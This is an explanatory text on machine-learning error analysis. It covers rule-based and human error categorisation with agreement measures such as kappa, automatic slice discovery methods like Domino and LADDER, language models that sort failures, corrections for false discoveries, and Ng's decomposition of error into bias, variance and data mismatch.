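Letting a program sort the errors can avoid disagreement between reviewers. Peychev and colleagues turned the expert panel's four ImageNet categories into rules and added two checks for faults in the labels. Their program tries the categories from least to most severe and assigns the first that fits.

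1. **Class overlap:** the prediction means the same as the reference label or includes it. For example, "tusker", an animal with tusks, is acceptable for an African elephant.
2. **Missing label:** the predicted object is in the image, according to a set of labels that allows several per image.
3. **Fine-grained:** the prediction and a correct label belong to the same group of similar classes. Peychev and colleagues drew up 161 such groups by hand, based on which classes an untrained person might confuse.
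4. **Fine-grained, out of vocabulary:** at least one of the ten most similar training images belongs to the same group as the prediction, and a model that matches images with words prefers a name that is not an ImageNet class.
5. **Non-prototypical:** the image is on the expert panel's list of unusual examples.
6. **Spurious correlation:** the predicted class and a correct label appear together in at least two other images.

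An error that fits none of these is a "model failure", which Peychev and colleagues consider the most severe kind.

They ran the program on 962 image models, too many for a panel to review. More accurate models had fewer errors, and a smaller share of those errors were model failures. For man-made objects, this share fell about three times as fast once accuracy (allowing several labels per image) exceeded 93%. At the same accuracy, models trained on larger image collections tended to have a smaller share of model failures. Model design made little difference. Fine-grained confusions accounted for up to 88% of the errors on animals and other organisms but at most 50% of those on man-made objects. Spurious correlations accounted for up to 15% of the best models' errors on man-made objects.

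Changing the order of the rules would not change the number of model failures, because an error counts as a model failure only if no rule fits it. The figure for spurious correlations depends much more on the order, because that rule comes last and covers only errors that no earlier rule fits.

#### Comparison with the expert panel

Peychev and colleagues compared the program with the panel on ViT-3B's 378 mistakes. The rows show the panel's categories, and the columns show the program's. The last column gives a kappa for each category, calculated from these counts by considering only whether the panel and the program each chose that category.

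| Panel's category | Fine-grained | Out of vocabulary | Non-prototypical | Spurious correlation | Model failure | Total | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | 192 | 15 | 0 | 10 | 25 | 242 | 0.54 |
| Out of vocabulary | 9 | 20 | 0 | 11 | 14 | 54 | 0.29 |
| Non-prototypical | 13 | 2 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 30 | 0.55 |
| Spurious correlation | 10 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 23 | 52 | 0.07 |
| Total | 224 | 49 | 12 | 31 | 62 | 378 | |

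On the 316 mistakes that the program could explain, it chose the panel's category 231 times, or 73.1%. That sounds like good agreement, but both methods put about 70% of these errors under "fine-grained" and would often have agreed by chance. The expected agreement is

(217 × 224 + 40 × 49 + 30 × 12 + 29 × 31) / 316² = 0.519,

where the first number in each product is the panel's total for the 316 errors and the second is the program's. Kappa is therefore (0.731 − 0.519)/(1 − 0.519), or about 0.44. For the second model, Greedy Soups, the agreement was 74.1% and kappa works out at about 0.41.

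The panel and the program agreed least on spurious correlations, where kappa was 0.07, barely better than chance. The panel assigned 52 errors to that category. The program assigned only 7 of those to it, along with 24 that the panel had sorted differently. A developer studying the model's spurious correlations would get two mostly different sets of images, depending on the method.

The "non-prototypical" row shows the effect of the priority rule by itself, because the program takes its list of unusual images from the panel and both methods therefore use the same list. The program put only 12 of the panel's 30 non-prototypical errors in that category. Of the other 18, 15 had already matched one of the two fine-grained rules, which the program applies earlier.

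Kappa does not show which method is right when they differ. *When does dough become a bagel?* acknowledges that some images could go into different categories because judgments of similarity and context are subjective. Peychev and colleagues reviewed the 85 errors that the two methods explained differently and found the panel's category clearly better in only 32. This is weaker evidence for the program than it seems, because the people who wrote the rules also judged the results.

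#### Whether repeatable rules are enough

In response to the problem of subjectivity, Peychev and colleagues argue that people will always differ, and even the same panel may change its mind over time, whereas their program gives the same answer every time. They also admit that the program's rules contain their own choices, such as the 161 groups. Another team would have drawn some of those groups differently and obtained different but equally repeatable counts.

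In *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) give an example of repeatable rules that were badly wrong. They used language models to write English exercises for schools, and an automatic evaluator commented on each exercise. A program then sorted the failed exercises by searching the comments for keywords. When a different language model independently relabeled 450 failures using the same comments and definitions, its agreement with the program had a kappa of only 0.27.

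The keyword program and the independent model disagreed most on "distractor quality", meaning poorly chosen wrong options. The program gave this label to 90.7% of the failed multiple-choice exercises and the model to 22.0%. The evaluator's comments on these exercises nearly always mention the wrong options, whatever the actual fault, so the program found its keywords even when the wrong options were fine. The independent model may have made mistakes too, but they are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

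The keyword counts had suggested three differences between kinds of exercise or areas of content, but only one appeared in both sets of labels. Unsuitable difficulty was more common among failed fill-in-the-blank exercises than among failed multiple-choice ones. Chen and colleagues withdrew their inference that phonetics and reference skills needed special tools. The keyword program had found faults suggesting this need in 17% to 22% of failures, but the independent model found them in 2% or less.

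Applying the same rule to every group gives a fair comparison only if the rule is about equally accurate in each. The keyword rule was much less accurate for multiple-choice exercises, which weakens the argument for using fixed rules to make comparisons. The ImageNet program may have a milder form of the same problem. Its groups average 9.8 classes for organisms but 5.3 for man-made objects, so a wrong prediction for an animal is more likely to fall in the right group by chance. This could explain some of the gap between 88% and 50% fine-grained errors, but probably not all of it, because animal classes in ImageNet are often hard to tell apart.

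A team that sorts errors automatically should have people label a random sample from each group it wants to compare. The labelers should work without seeing the program's answers, which could influence them.

### Independent double coding

The simplest and most useful safeguard is to have two people sort at least some of the errors independently, and to publish how often the two agreed before discussing the errors. Discussion improves the final categories because one reviewer may have noticed something the other missed. But agreement measured afterward doesn't show how hard the sorting was, because a successful discussion always brings it to 100%.

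*Beyond the Keyword* (2026) reports both stages for a set of 1,000 Arabic posts about anxiety. The task was to assign classes to posts rather than categories to errors, but agreement is measured in the same way. Two native speakers initially agreed on 51.1% of the posts, with a kappa of 0.378. The final labels alone would not have shown that almost half the posts had been in dispute. The first-round answers also show that the three most common types of disagreement, which made up half of the total, were all between a named category and the residual one, so the definition of the residual category is the first thing to rewrite.

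Reviewers can use disagreements to improve the category definitions, as long as they test the new wording on new examples. In *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025), two annotators with teaching experience worked through three batches, discussing their disagreements and revising the guidelines after each. They chose the same error tag for 63% of the examples in the first batch, 69% in the second and 76% in the third. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, rose from 0.60 to 0.79.

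Some of that improvement may come from an understanding that the two annotators share but haven't written down, as seems to have happened with the European summit codebook. A third person who missed the discussions can check whether the guidelines work on their own.

Better definitions won't remove every disagreement. Suppose one reviewer counts 61 blurry photographs and 43 great cats among 100 errors, while the other counts 40 and 44. Averaging the counts would put blur ahead, 50.5 to 43.5, and hide that the reviewers rank the two categories differently. Publishing both sets of counts is more informative. The disagreement matters for choosing a project only if the two sets lead to different choices, in which case the team needs a sharper definition of blur or a direct test of its effect.

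### Letting an error have several categories

Letting reviewers assign several categories to one error avoids arbitrary choices when more than one applies. It also makes agreement harder to measure, because ordinary kappa assumes one category per error. A simple solution is to treat each category as a separate yes-or-no question and calculate a kappa for each. *SpatialViz-Bench* (2025), a test of spatial reasoning, does this for six sources of error and reports kappas from 0.75 to 1.00, with an average of 0.88. It is important to publish the separate values because an average can hide a category that reviewers can't apply consistently.

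Requiring two reviewers to tick exactly the same set of categories is much stricter than measuring their agreement on each category separately. If they agree on each of five categories 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, their full sets will match only 59% of the time (0.9^5). *ArabiGEE* (2026), a classification of Arabic grammar errors, reports 78.7% agreement by this standard on 1,000 pairs of words.

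However, letting reviewers tick several categories can replace one kind of disagreement with another. In *ArabiGEE*, almost a quarter of the disagreements were about how many errors a word contained. The annotators also disagreed more often about whether a broad kind of error was present than about its exact type once both had seen it. One reviewer may tick "blurry" at the slightest softness and another only when the animal is hard to make out. Defining each category with a clear threshold is therefore even more important when reviewers can tick more than one.

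For most teams, allowing multiple ticks per error is still the best default. The team can apply any priority rule to the ticks later, but it can't recover them if the table records only one category per error. It should also report how many errors have each tick alone. In the earlier example, "50 blurry, of which 20 have no other tick" means that fixing blur might remove between 20 and 50 errors, if the ticks mark real causes.

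### Merging categories

Some sets of categories are easier to apply than others. In *Revisiting Classification Taxonomy for Grammatical Errors*, Zou, Ye and colleagues (2025) had the same three annotators sort grammatical errors under four published schemes. The average kappa between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.63 for a scheme from 1974 to 0.80 for one from 2017. The 1974 scheme has separate categories for "simple predicate missing: be" and "be missing", which annotators could easily confuse. It also had no named category for 84% of the 487 errors in the study's dataset.

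Merging categories that reviewers confuse never lowers percent agreement, but it can lower kappa because agreement by chance rises too. In the ImageNet comparison, if "fine-grained" and "fine-grained, out of vocabulary" became one category, the panel and the program would agree on 255 of the 316 errors instead of 231. Agreement would rise from 73.1% to 80.7%, but kappa would drop from 0.44 to 0.32. The merged category would contain more than 80% of the errors, so the panel and the program would often agree on it by chance.

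When merging categories does raise kappa, the gain may be small. In *Beyond the Keyword*, merging the residual category with the one most often confused with it raised kappa only from 0.378 to 0.403.

Merging categories can also create new overlaps. Zou and colleagues merged some categories in each of the four schemes and measured how often a language model was confident that more than one category applied to the same error. The overlap decreased in three schemes. In the 2017 scheme, for example, they combined conjunctions, particles and prepositions into "function words", so nobody had to decide whether a word like "up" was a particle or a preposition. But the overlap increased in a scheme from 2023. Spelling, contractions and capitalization had been clearly separate categories, and they were merged into "single-word level error", which also seemed to fit errors in pronouns. These results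 rely on one model's stated confidence, and the study did not repeat the test with human annotators.

Agreement alone is therefore a poor reason to merge categories. A better test is whether the team would treat the two categories differently. If the same new training images would help with "too dark" and "strong shadow", separating them takes effort and has no benefit. Out-of-vocabulary errors need a different fix, because more training images of the existing ImageNet classes would not give the butterflyfish a class of its own. That distinction is worth keeping even if reviewers find it difficult, and the team should work on defining it more clearly.

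### The one fix that would suffice

When a failure fits more than one category, some researchers choose the one whose correction alone would make the prediction correct. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026), which compares two models that answer questions about images and write captions for them, assigns each failure to this "most proximal cause". Its three main categories are failing to see a prominent object, describing the right object wrongly, and giving an answer that is typical of such scenes but ignores the image.

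This rule rightly assigns errors by cause and remedy instead of by an arbitrary order, but it often fails to break a tie. In the 30 errors with both blur and similar classes, if both factors are needed to cause the error, removing either one would correct it, so both categories qualify. If either factor is enough to cause the error, removing only one would not help, so neither qualifies. The rule picks a single category only when one factor causes the error by itself and the other just happens to be present.

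It also requires knowing how the classifier would have treated a corrected photograph, which a reviewer can't see. In Erol's study, the language model that assigned the categories had even less information. It received the question, the reference answer and the prediction as text, without the image, so it could not check whether an object was prominent or whether the answer ignored the scene. Erol notes this limitation and leaves measuring agreement between raters to future work.

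The rule becomes useful when someone makes the correction and runs the model again, as Wu and colleagues did when they replaced the distracting names in their question-answering texts. For the 30 shared errors, that would mean testing a sharp version of each photograph, then the blurry version with the similar class removed from the options, then both changes together. The results would separate errors that need both factors from errors that either factor can cause, so no priority rule would be needed.

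## Finding groups of errors automatically

A reviewer's spreadsheet has columns only for properties that somebody has thought of. If nobody suspects that concrete floors matter, the misclassified zoo lions end up under "blurry" or "other", and counting the errors in each column will not reveal what the lions share. Recorded information such as a patient's age or the type of scanner helps only if it matches the problem. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a study of medical imaging, points out that clinically important failures often do not match the information that developers have.

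### Hidden stratification in X-rays

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes hidden stratification, in which a class contains unrecognized subsets on which a classifier may do much worse. Its main example is a classifier that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the classifier's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then recorded which test images showed a drain.

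| Cases of collapsed lung | AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| All | 0.87 | – |

AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients already receiving treatment. The classifier did worst on untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis can be fatal. The smaller number of untreated cases may explain part of the gap in precision, but AUC does not depend on how common the cases are.

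The same study describes a hip-fracture classifier with an AUC of 0.994 that found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. There were just 38 subtle fractures, so the 90.0% figure depends on about four misses.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find such subsets without a radiologist. They represented each test image by the list of numbers that the classifier computes just before its prediction. They then grouped the images with k-means clustering, which divides examples into a chosen number of groups by assigning each example to the nearest group center. In a cluster with many errors, 17% of the collapsed lungs had drains, compared with 84% in a cluster with few errors.

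The method failed on a collection of bone and joint X-rays. The classifier's AUC was 0.98 for images showing metal hardware and 0.76 for those showing degenerative joint disease, but the clusters hardly separated either kind from the rest. Hardware appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other, and joint disease in 12% and 8%.

Even in the successful case with drains, it helped that the radiologist already knew what to look for. Someone seeing the high-error cluster for the first time would have had to notice that something was missing from the images.

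### What slice discovery looks for

A slice is a subset of the data whose members share a recognizable property, such as "collapsed lungs without a drain". Slice discovery is the automatic search for slices on which a classifier does badly. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, give a formal definition. The search starts with a trained classifier and a set of labeled examples. The classifier underperforms on a slice S if

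accuracy on S < accuracy outside S − ε,

where ε is a margin that the developer chooses.

The search returns a set of functions ψ_1, ψ_2 and so on. Each one takes an example and returns 1 if the example belongs to its group and 0 if it does not. The search succeeds if, for every true slice S, at least one function ψ satisfies

P(example is in S | ψ = 1) > β.

Under this definition, more than a share β of the examples the function selects must belong to the slice, but the function does not have to find the whole slice. If 500 X-rays show a collapsed lung without a drain, a function that selects only ten of them would succeed. Those ten might be enough for a radiologist to recognize the problem, but not to estimate the error rate on the slice.

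### How Domino works

Domino, the method that Eyuboglu and colleagues propose, has three steps.

The first step is to turn each input into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that similar inputs have similar lists. For ordinary photographs, Domino uses CLIP, which embeds images and text in the same space, so the embedding of a lion photograph is close to that of the phrase "a photo of a lion".

The second step sorts the examples into slices with a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several groups and estimates what each group looks like. Each slice j has a typical embedding with some spread around it, a distribution of reference labels and a distribution of predictions. For example i, let z_i be the embedding, y_i the reference label and ŷ_i the prediction. Domino chooses the slices that maximize

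Σ_i log Σ_j P(S_j) · P(z_i | S_j) · P(y_i | S_j)^γ · P(ŷ_i | S_j)^γ.

P(S_j) is the share of examples in slice j, and the other three factors measure how well the example's embedding, label and prediction fit that slice. The algorithm alternates between estimating which slice each example belongs to and updating the slices to fit those estimates.

The exponent γ sets how much weight the label and prediction get relative to the embedding. Suppose a great cat misclassified as a house cat could belong to either of two slices. Both contain mostly great cats, but the classifier predicts "house cat" for 80% of the images in slice A and 20% in slice B. With γ = 1, the prediction favors slice A by 4 to 1. With γ = 10, the value used in the experiments, it favors A by 4^10 to 1, or about a million to one. With γ = 0, the label and prediction have no effect, and the method just groups similar images.

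A high weight γ helps because an embedding contains many numbers, which can easily outweigh a single label and prediction. But if γ is too high, the slices may contain errors of the same type that have nothing visible in common. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise lowering γ when slices look incoherent and raising it when they contain too few errors.

Domino fits 25 slices and returns those whose labels and predictions differ most. To describe each slice, its third step averages the embeddings in the slice, subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class, and finds the phrase whose embedding best matches the result. Without the subtraction, the best description of a slice of lions would usually be "lion", but the developer wants to know what distinguishes these lions from others. For ImageNet, the candidate phrases came from the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia.

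#### How often it finds a known slice

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 test cases, each pairing a dataset with a trained classifier that had a known weak slice. Some slices were rare in training, some had many wrong labels, and some broke a correlation that held in the rest of the data. Domino identified the slice in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On the photographs, its top-ranked description was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

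The true success rate may be somewhat higher, because a trained classifier can have weak slices that nobody planted, and finding one of those would count as a failure.

For slices that broke a correlation the classifier had learned, dividing the photographs by confusion matrix cell worked better than Domino's mixture model. If a bird detector has learned to rely on the sky, for example, most of its false alarms will be pictures of empty sky, so the false alarm cell already contains the slice. It therefore makes sense to look through the examples in the largest error cells before trying a more elaborate method.

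On photographs, CLIP's embeddings gave much better results than the classifier's own, though the gap was much smaller for errors caused by correlations. A classifier that relies on the sky must represent the sky internally, but it may discard details it does not use. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) raises the same objection to clustering a network's embeddings: networks learn to ignore variations that are irrelevant to the class, which can include differences in how an image was taken. CLIP may not solve this, because the captions it learns from rarely mention such differences.

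### What people conclude from a slice

A group of images is useful only if someone can work out what it shows about the classifier. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether 15 computer science students could do this. The students were shown sets of 20 photographs of one kind of object, such as broccoli or skis, along with which objects a model had failed to detect. For each set, they wrote a hypothesis describing a group on which the model did badly. Some sets came from Domino, some from PlaneSpot, a similar method, and some were random samples of the model's errors.

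The researchers then looked for photographs that fitted each hypothesis, whether or not the model had classified them correctly. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on that kind of object in general. They found enough matching photographs to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

| Source of the 20 photographs | Correct hypotheses | Photographs fitting the hypothesis, on average |
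|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Students found more fitting photographs in the sets from both methods than in the random sets, and these differences were statistically significant. For the share of correct hypotheses, only the difference between Domino and the random errors was significant. Domino helped, but more than a quarter of the hypotheses it led to were wrong.

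A hypothesis that fitted most of the photographs was no more likely to be correct. Among those from Domino and PlaneSpot that fitted at least 15 of the 20, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the methods look for errors. Suppose a model misses broccoli in 30% of all photographs, including 60 of 200 photographs of pizza. A slice could contain 20 of those 60 misses, and people who saw it would probably conclude that pizza was the problem. But the model found the broccoli in the other 140 pizza photographs, so its error rate on pizza is the same as its overall rate.

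People also interpreted the same slice differently. Three students described each slice, and all three descriptions were equivalent for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot and all different for 30%. A team that uses slice discovery should therefore have several people describe each slice, then measure the error rate on all examples that fit each description. The error ratio introduced earlier serves this purpose.

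### Language models that propose hypotheses

Newer methods have a language model suggest what might be wrong and then test the suggestion on the data. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) starts with the difference between the average embeddings of a class's correctly classified and misclassified images. It then searches a collection of captions or medical reports for the sentences closest to this difference. For the collapsed-lung classifier, these sentences often mentioned chest tubes.

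A language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, reads these sentences without seeing any images. It proposes properties that the classifier may rely on and writes several test sentences for each. LADDER uses the similarity between an image and the test sentences to decide whether the image has the property. If the images without the property have an error rate at least 10% above that of the whole class, they form an error slice.

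Ghosh and colleagues tested LADDER on three collections of photographs and three of medical images. They report that it found known slices more precisely than Domino, with an improvement of about 50% on medical images. It can also express relations that a list of tags would miss, such as a yellow box always being to the left of a red one. But it depends on what the text mentions. If no report mentions drains, the language model must either suggest them without evidence or draw on other records.

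Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, extend the approach to object detectors, which may find one bicycle in a photograph and miss another. Their method has three stages:

1. A language model proposes hypotheses such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". It bases some on a description of the task and others on captions of regions in the images.
2. A second model, which can see the images, judges whether each region fits a hypothesis. The method turns its preference for "yes" over "no" into a score between 0 and 1.
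3. The method keeps a hypothesis if errors become more common as the score rises, considering only regions with scores above 0.5.

In one example, the third stage confirmed that dumpsters resembling trucks caused systematic errors. It rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend, and was inconclusive for cars hidden by trees because there were too few of them.

To evaluate GH-ESD, Zhang and colleagues collected errors that several models made on about 12,000 images. Three experts defined 42 kinds of error, half for detection and half for segmentation (outlining objects exactly). Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these definitions. For each kind of detection error, the researchers measured precision at 10, the share of the ten highest-ranked examples that belonged to it. GH-ESD scored 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, a method that searches combinations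 of tags.

Two details weaken this result as evidence of discovery. Hypotheses based only on the task description scored 0.62, while those based only on the captions scored 0.21. Most of the success therefore came from problems that a language model could anticipate without seeing the data, and a developer might have thought of those too. The benchmark also corrects any wrong prediction that fits none of the experts' definitions. A real dataset contains many such errors, and they can produce misleading patterns.

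The comparison between older methods is also unsettled. The table gives the precision figures that Zhang and colleagues report for three collections of photographs with known spurious correlations. For NICO++, which has three versions, it includes only the one with the strongest correlation.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| LADDER | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
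| GH-ESD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

Domino does better than LADDER on the first two, although Ghosh and colleagues found LADDER better in all their experiments. Waterbirds and CelebA are also well-known examples of spurious correlations, so a language model's training data may describe their flaws. A team choosing a method should test it on the team's own data, with a weakness the team has planted.

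### Language models that write the categories

Slice discovery groups inputs, but a language model can also read the wrong answers and write a set of error categories. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, mentioned earlier for its use of a judge model, introduces a procedure for this called ErrorMap. Applied to about 7,000 failures by 83 language models on 35 datasets, ErrorMap produced a list of 17 categories called ErrorAtlas.

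For each failure, the judge receives the question, the wrong answer, any reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct solution requires, checks the wrong answer against each requirement, and names the first major mistake. A language model then processes these names in batches of up to 500, drafting a list of categories and revising it after each batch. It then assigns each failure to one category, and can divide each category into subcategories in the same way.

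The most common category was "missing required element" (15.6% of the failures), as when an answer gives only one solution to an equation that has three. The next most common were "specification misinterpretation" (11.5%) and "logical reasoning error" (9.1%).

By the researchers' measure, the 17 categories covered 95.2% of the failures. To test the assignments, they showed a different language model a failure with its assigned category and a random other one. The model picked the assigned category 92% of the time.

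This test is easy to pass. Suppose the procedure always chose the second-best of the 17 categories. Only one of the 16 alternatives would be better, so a perfect judge would still prefer the assigned category in 15 of 16 comparisons, or 94%. The result shows that the assignments are usually sensible, but not that they are the best available.

The researchers also compared ErrorMap with a manual analysis of GPT-4o's errors on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, and found similar proportions of errors in corresponding categories. As with the reviewers discussed earlier, the two methods could produce similar proportions without putting the same errors in the same categories.

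The instructions also influence the categories. They tell the model to name general abilities instead of subjects, so "incorrect anatomical knowledge" becomes "factual error". This makes datasets easier to compare, but a hospital might need to know that the mistakes were about anatomy. The instructions forbid vague categories such as "other" in the model's draft list, but the model may use "other" when assigning failures to categories.

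### How instructions shape the result

The influence of instructions is especially clear in *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well AI models read laboratory images. It has 161 questions about images such as cell photographs and diagrams of DNA. The best models answered only 26.5% correctly when they had to respond without tools.

Another language model sorted the failures into seven categories. For each failure, it received the question, the reference answer, and the tested model's wrong answer and written reasoning. Like the sorting model in Erol's study, it did not receive the image, so it could not distinguish an overlooked detail from a misunderstood one.

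The instructions also steered it toward attributing errors to a lack of scientific knowledge. It had to avoid "generic labels such as raw perception," and most of the categories were defined as gaps in that knowledge. A counting error, for instance, meant not knowing which objects to count. No category covered cases where the model applied the right rule but failed to detect an object.

In one such failure, GPT-5.6 Sol had to count the outlined cells that lay entirely within an image. It correctly excluded the cells touching the edge but counted five instead of six. The error went into the counting category, even though the model had apparently followed the rule.

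In the published results, the counting category is called "visual quantification error". It was the most common category for all ten models, making up 28% to 42% of their failures. Readers would probably take these for failures of vision if they saw only the results, but for gaps in knowledge if they saw the instructions, and the percentages don't show which interpretation is right.

A second experiment gives better evidence. Lau and colleagues let the models write and run code to enlarge, crop and measure the images. Accuracy rose from 24.4% to 65.8% for Claude Opus 5 and from 20.9% to 64.2% for Kimi K3, but fell for a weaker model, GLM-4.6V. The models had no internet access, so they could not look up missing facts. Lau and colleagues conclude that the models already had much of the necessary knowledge but could not apply it when looking at the image directly. The tools may not explain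 the whole gain, because the models could also look at an image repeatedly before answering. Each attempt used at least ten times as many tokens, the small units of data that such models process and produce.

Anyone using a language model to sort errors should give it the same evidence a human reviewer would need and include a category for each explanation under consideration. Repeating the sort with reworded instructions would show which results depend on the wording. People should also check a sample of the sorted errors. In *VIALS*, experts agreed with the grading model 99.9% of the time, but Lau and colleagues report no such check for the sorting model.

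### False discoveries and fresh data

An automatic search can examine thousands of groups, and some will have high error rates purely by chance. Suppose a classifier gets 10% of images wrong, regardless of what they show, and someone divides 5,000 images at random into 100 groups of 50. Each group contains five errors on average, but has about a 2.5% chance of containing ten or more. On average, two or three of the 100 groups will therefore have at least twice the normal error rate, and the chance of at least one such group is about 92%. A person who looks at the images in one of these groups may well find something that many of them share.

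The number of false positives grows with the number of groups tested. In the comparison with GH-ESD, HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations of tags. Even if none of them were related to errors, a test with the usual 5% threshold would still flag about 183 of them on average.

One remedy is a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 100 groups a 5% threshold becomes 0.05%. In the example above, a group of 50 would then need at least 14 errors to count as a discovery. This prevents most false discoveries but also misses real ones. A group with a true error rate of 20%, twice the normal rate, would reach 14 errors only about 11% of the time.

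The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false discoveries among the groups that the search reports, instead of trying to avoid even one. Each group first gets a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the group were no different from the rest. The procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

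p-value ≤ (rank / number of tests) × q,

where q is the acceptable share of false discoveries. It then reports that group and every group ranked above it. With 100 tests and q = 5%, the tenth-smallest p-value would have to be 0.5% or less.

Zhang and colleagues tried this correction with a version of GH-ESD that uses a standard correlation test, and report that the results remained stable. Their main version has no such protection. It measures the trend in many overlapping score ranges and keeps the steepest, which makes a chance trend more likely to pass.

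These corrections require a count of everything the search tried, which is hard to get when a person browses clusters or a language model discards ideas. Checking the result on fresh data avoids this difficulty. The team searches one part of the development set, writes down a few hypotheses and tests only those on a part that the search did not use. If the classifier gets 10% of images wrong overall, a group that stood out by chance should have about 20 errors in 200 fresh images from that group, while a group with a true error rate of 20% should have about 40.

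The team has to choose the fresh images by the written description, without looking at the predictions. Domino uses the prediction to decide which slice an image belongs to, so selecting the fresh images in the same way would tend to put errors into the high-error slice again, even if they had nothing else in common. It is safer to have a reviewer who cannot see the predictions mark every image that fits the description, such as every image of a collapsed lung without a drain, before calculating the error rate.

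## Separating irreducible error from limits of the model and of the data

A team can learn something about the causes of errors by measuring error rates on several sets of data and subtracting one rate from another, without reading any examples.

The Bayes error rate is the lowest error rate any classifier could reach with the given inputs. For example, if 90% of the photographs that look exactly like a certain blurry one show a cat and 10% show a small dog, the best possible classifier labels them all "cat" and is wrong on 10% of them. For two classes, if η(x) is the probability of the first class given the input x, the Bayes error rate is the average of min(η(x), 1 − η(x)) over all inputs.

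The Bayes error rate depends on what the inputs contain. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) built simulated tasks for which they could calculate it exactly. One task is to predict from a short memo whether a conference will accept a paper. The rate is 3.4% if the memo covers all eight quality factors, 9.1% if it omits novelty, and 10.9% if it omits both novelty and technical validity. Error that is irreducible with one kind of input can therefore be lowered with more informative inputs, such as a sharper photograph or an extra measurement.

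### Four error rates and their differences

Suppose a cat detector is trained on website pictures, but its users send phone pictures. Ng recommends holding back a random part of the website pictures from training, in addition to the usual development set of phone pictures. The team can then compare four error rates.

| Measurement | Error rate | Increase | What the increase estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
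| People, on website pictures | 1% | 1 point | Bayes error rate |
| Detector, on the pictures it learned from | 5% | 4 points | Avoidable bias |
| Detector, on unseen website pictures | 6% | 1 point | Variance |
| Detector, on phone pictures | 10% | 4 points | Data mismatch |

Avoidable bias is the amount by which a model's error on the training pictures exceeds the Bayes error rate. A larger model, a more suitable design, more informative input features or weaker regularization may reduce it (regularization keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely). More training pictures usually don't help.

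Variance is the extra error on new pictures of the same kind. More training data is the most reliable remedy, and stronger regularization or stopping training earlier may also help.

Data mismatch is the extra error on the pictures that users send. The team should find out how the phone pictures differ from the website pictures and look for training pictures that resemble the phone pictures. Avoidable bias and data mismatch matter most in this example, so doubling the number of website pictures would probably waste effort. Statisticians define bias and variance differently, but Ng's versions are easier to measure.

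A high training error may mean that the model is too small, that the training procedure stopped short of the best parameters, or that the procedure maximizes the wrong score. Ng's lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, give a test for the last two causes, using a spam filter that does worse than another filter of the same mathematical form. The team copies the better filter's parameters into its own filter and calculates the score that its training procedure tries to maximize. If the copied parameters score higher than the team's own, the procedure failed to find the best parameters. If they score lower but still filter spam better, the procedure is maximizing the wrong score.

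The differences are also subject to chance. With 1,000 unseen website pictures, the 95% interval for the variance in the table runs from about −0.5 to 2.5 points, so the true variance may be zero. If there are also 1,000 phone pictures, the interval for data mismatch is about 1.6 to 6.4 points.

### When human error is a poor stand-in

The division depends heavily on the estimate of the Bayes error rate. In one of Ng's examples, a speech recognizer gets 15% of training clips and 30% of development clips wrong. If people could understand every clip, avoidable bias and variance would each be 15 points. But if 14% of the clips are too noisy for anyone to understand, avoidable bias is only 1 point, and a larger model would help little.

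People also differ in skill. In another example, untrained people misread 15% of X-rays, junior doctors 10%, experienced doctors 5% and a team of doctors 2%. The team's figure is the best estimate of the Bayes error rate, because nobody can do better than that rate. It is still an upper limit, since a classifier may use details that no doctor notices.

Once a classifier does better than people, their error rate is no longer a useful estimate of the Bayes error rate. If people get 10% of clips wrong and a speech recognizer gets 8% wrong, the Bayes error rate is at most 8%, but it could be 7% or 1%. Ng advises looking for a subset on which people still do better, such as very fast speech, and using their error rate there as the estimate.

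Wrong labels also distort the calculation. Suppose the team measured people's 1% error rate against carefully checked labels, but 2% of the training labels are wrong at random. A detector as accurate as people would then disagree with about 3% of the training labels, and the avoidable bias in the table would be about 2 points instead of 4.

A large network can memorize almost its entire training set, including the wrong labels. If its training error is 0%, the same subtraction gives an avoidable bias of −1 point and a variance of 6 points. Ng interprets a negative avoidable bias as a sign of memorization and recommends working on variance. But one of the 6 points is the Bayes error rate, which more data cannot remove. The other five could come from too little data or from a design poorly suited to the task, and the training error no longer helps distinguish the two.

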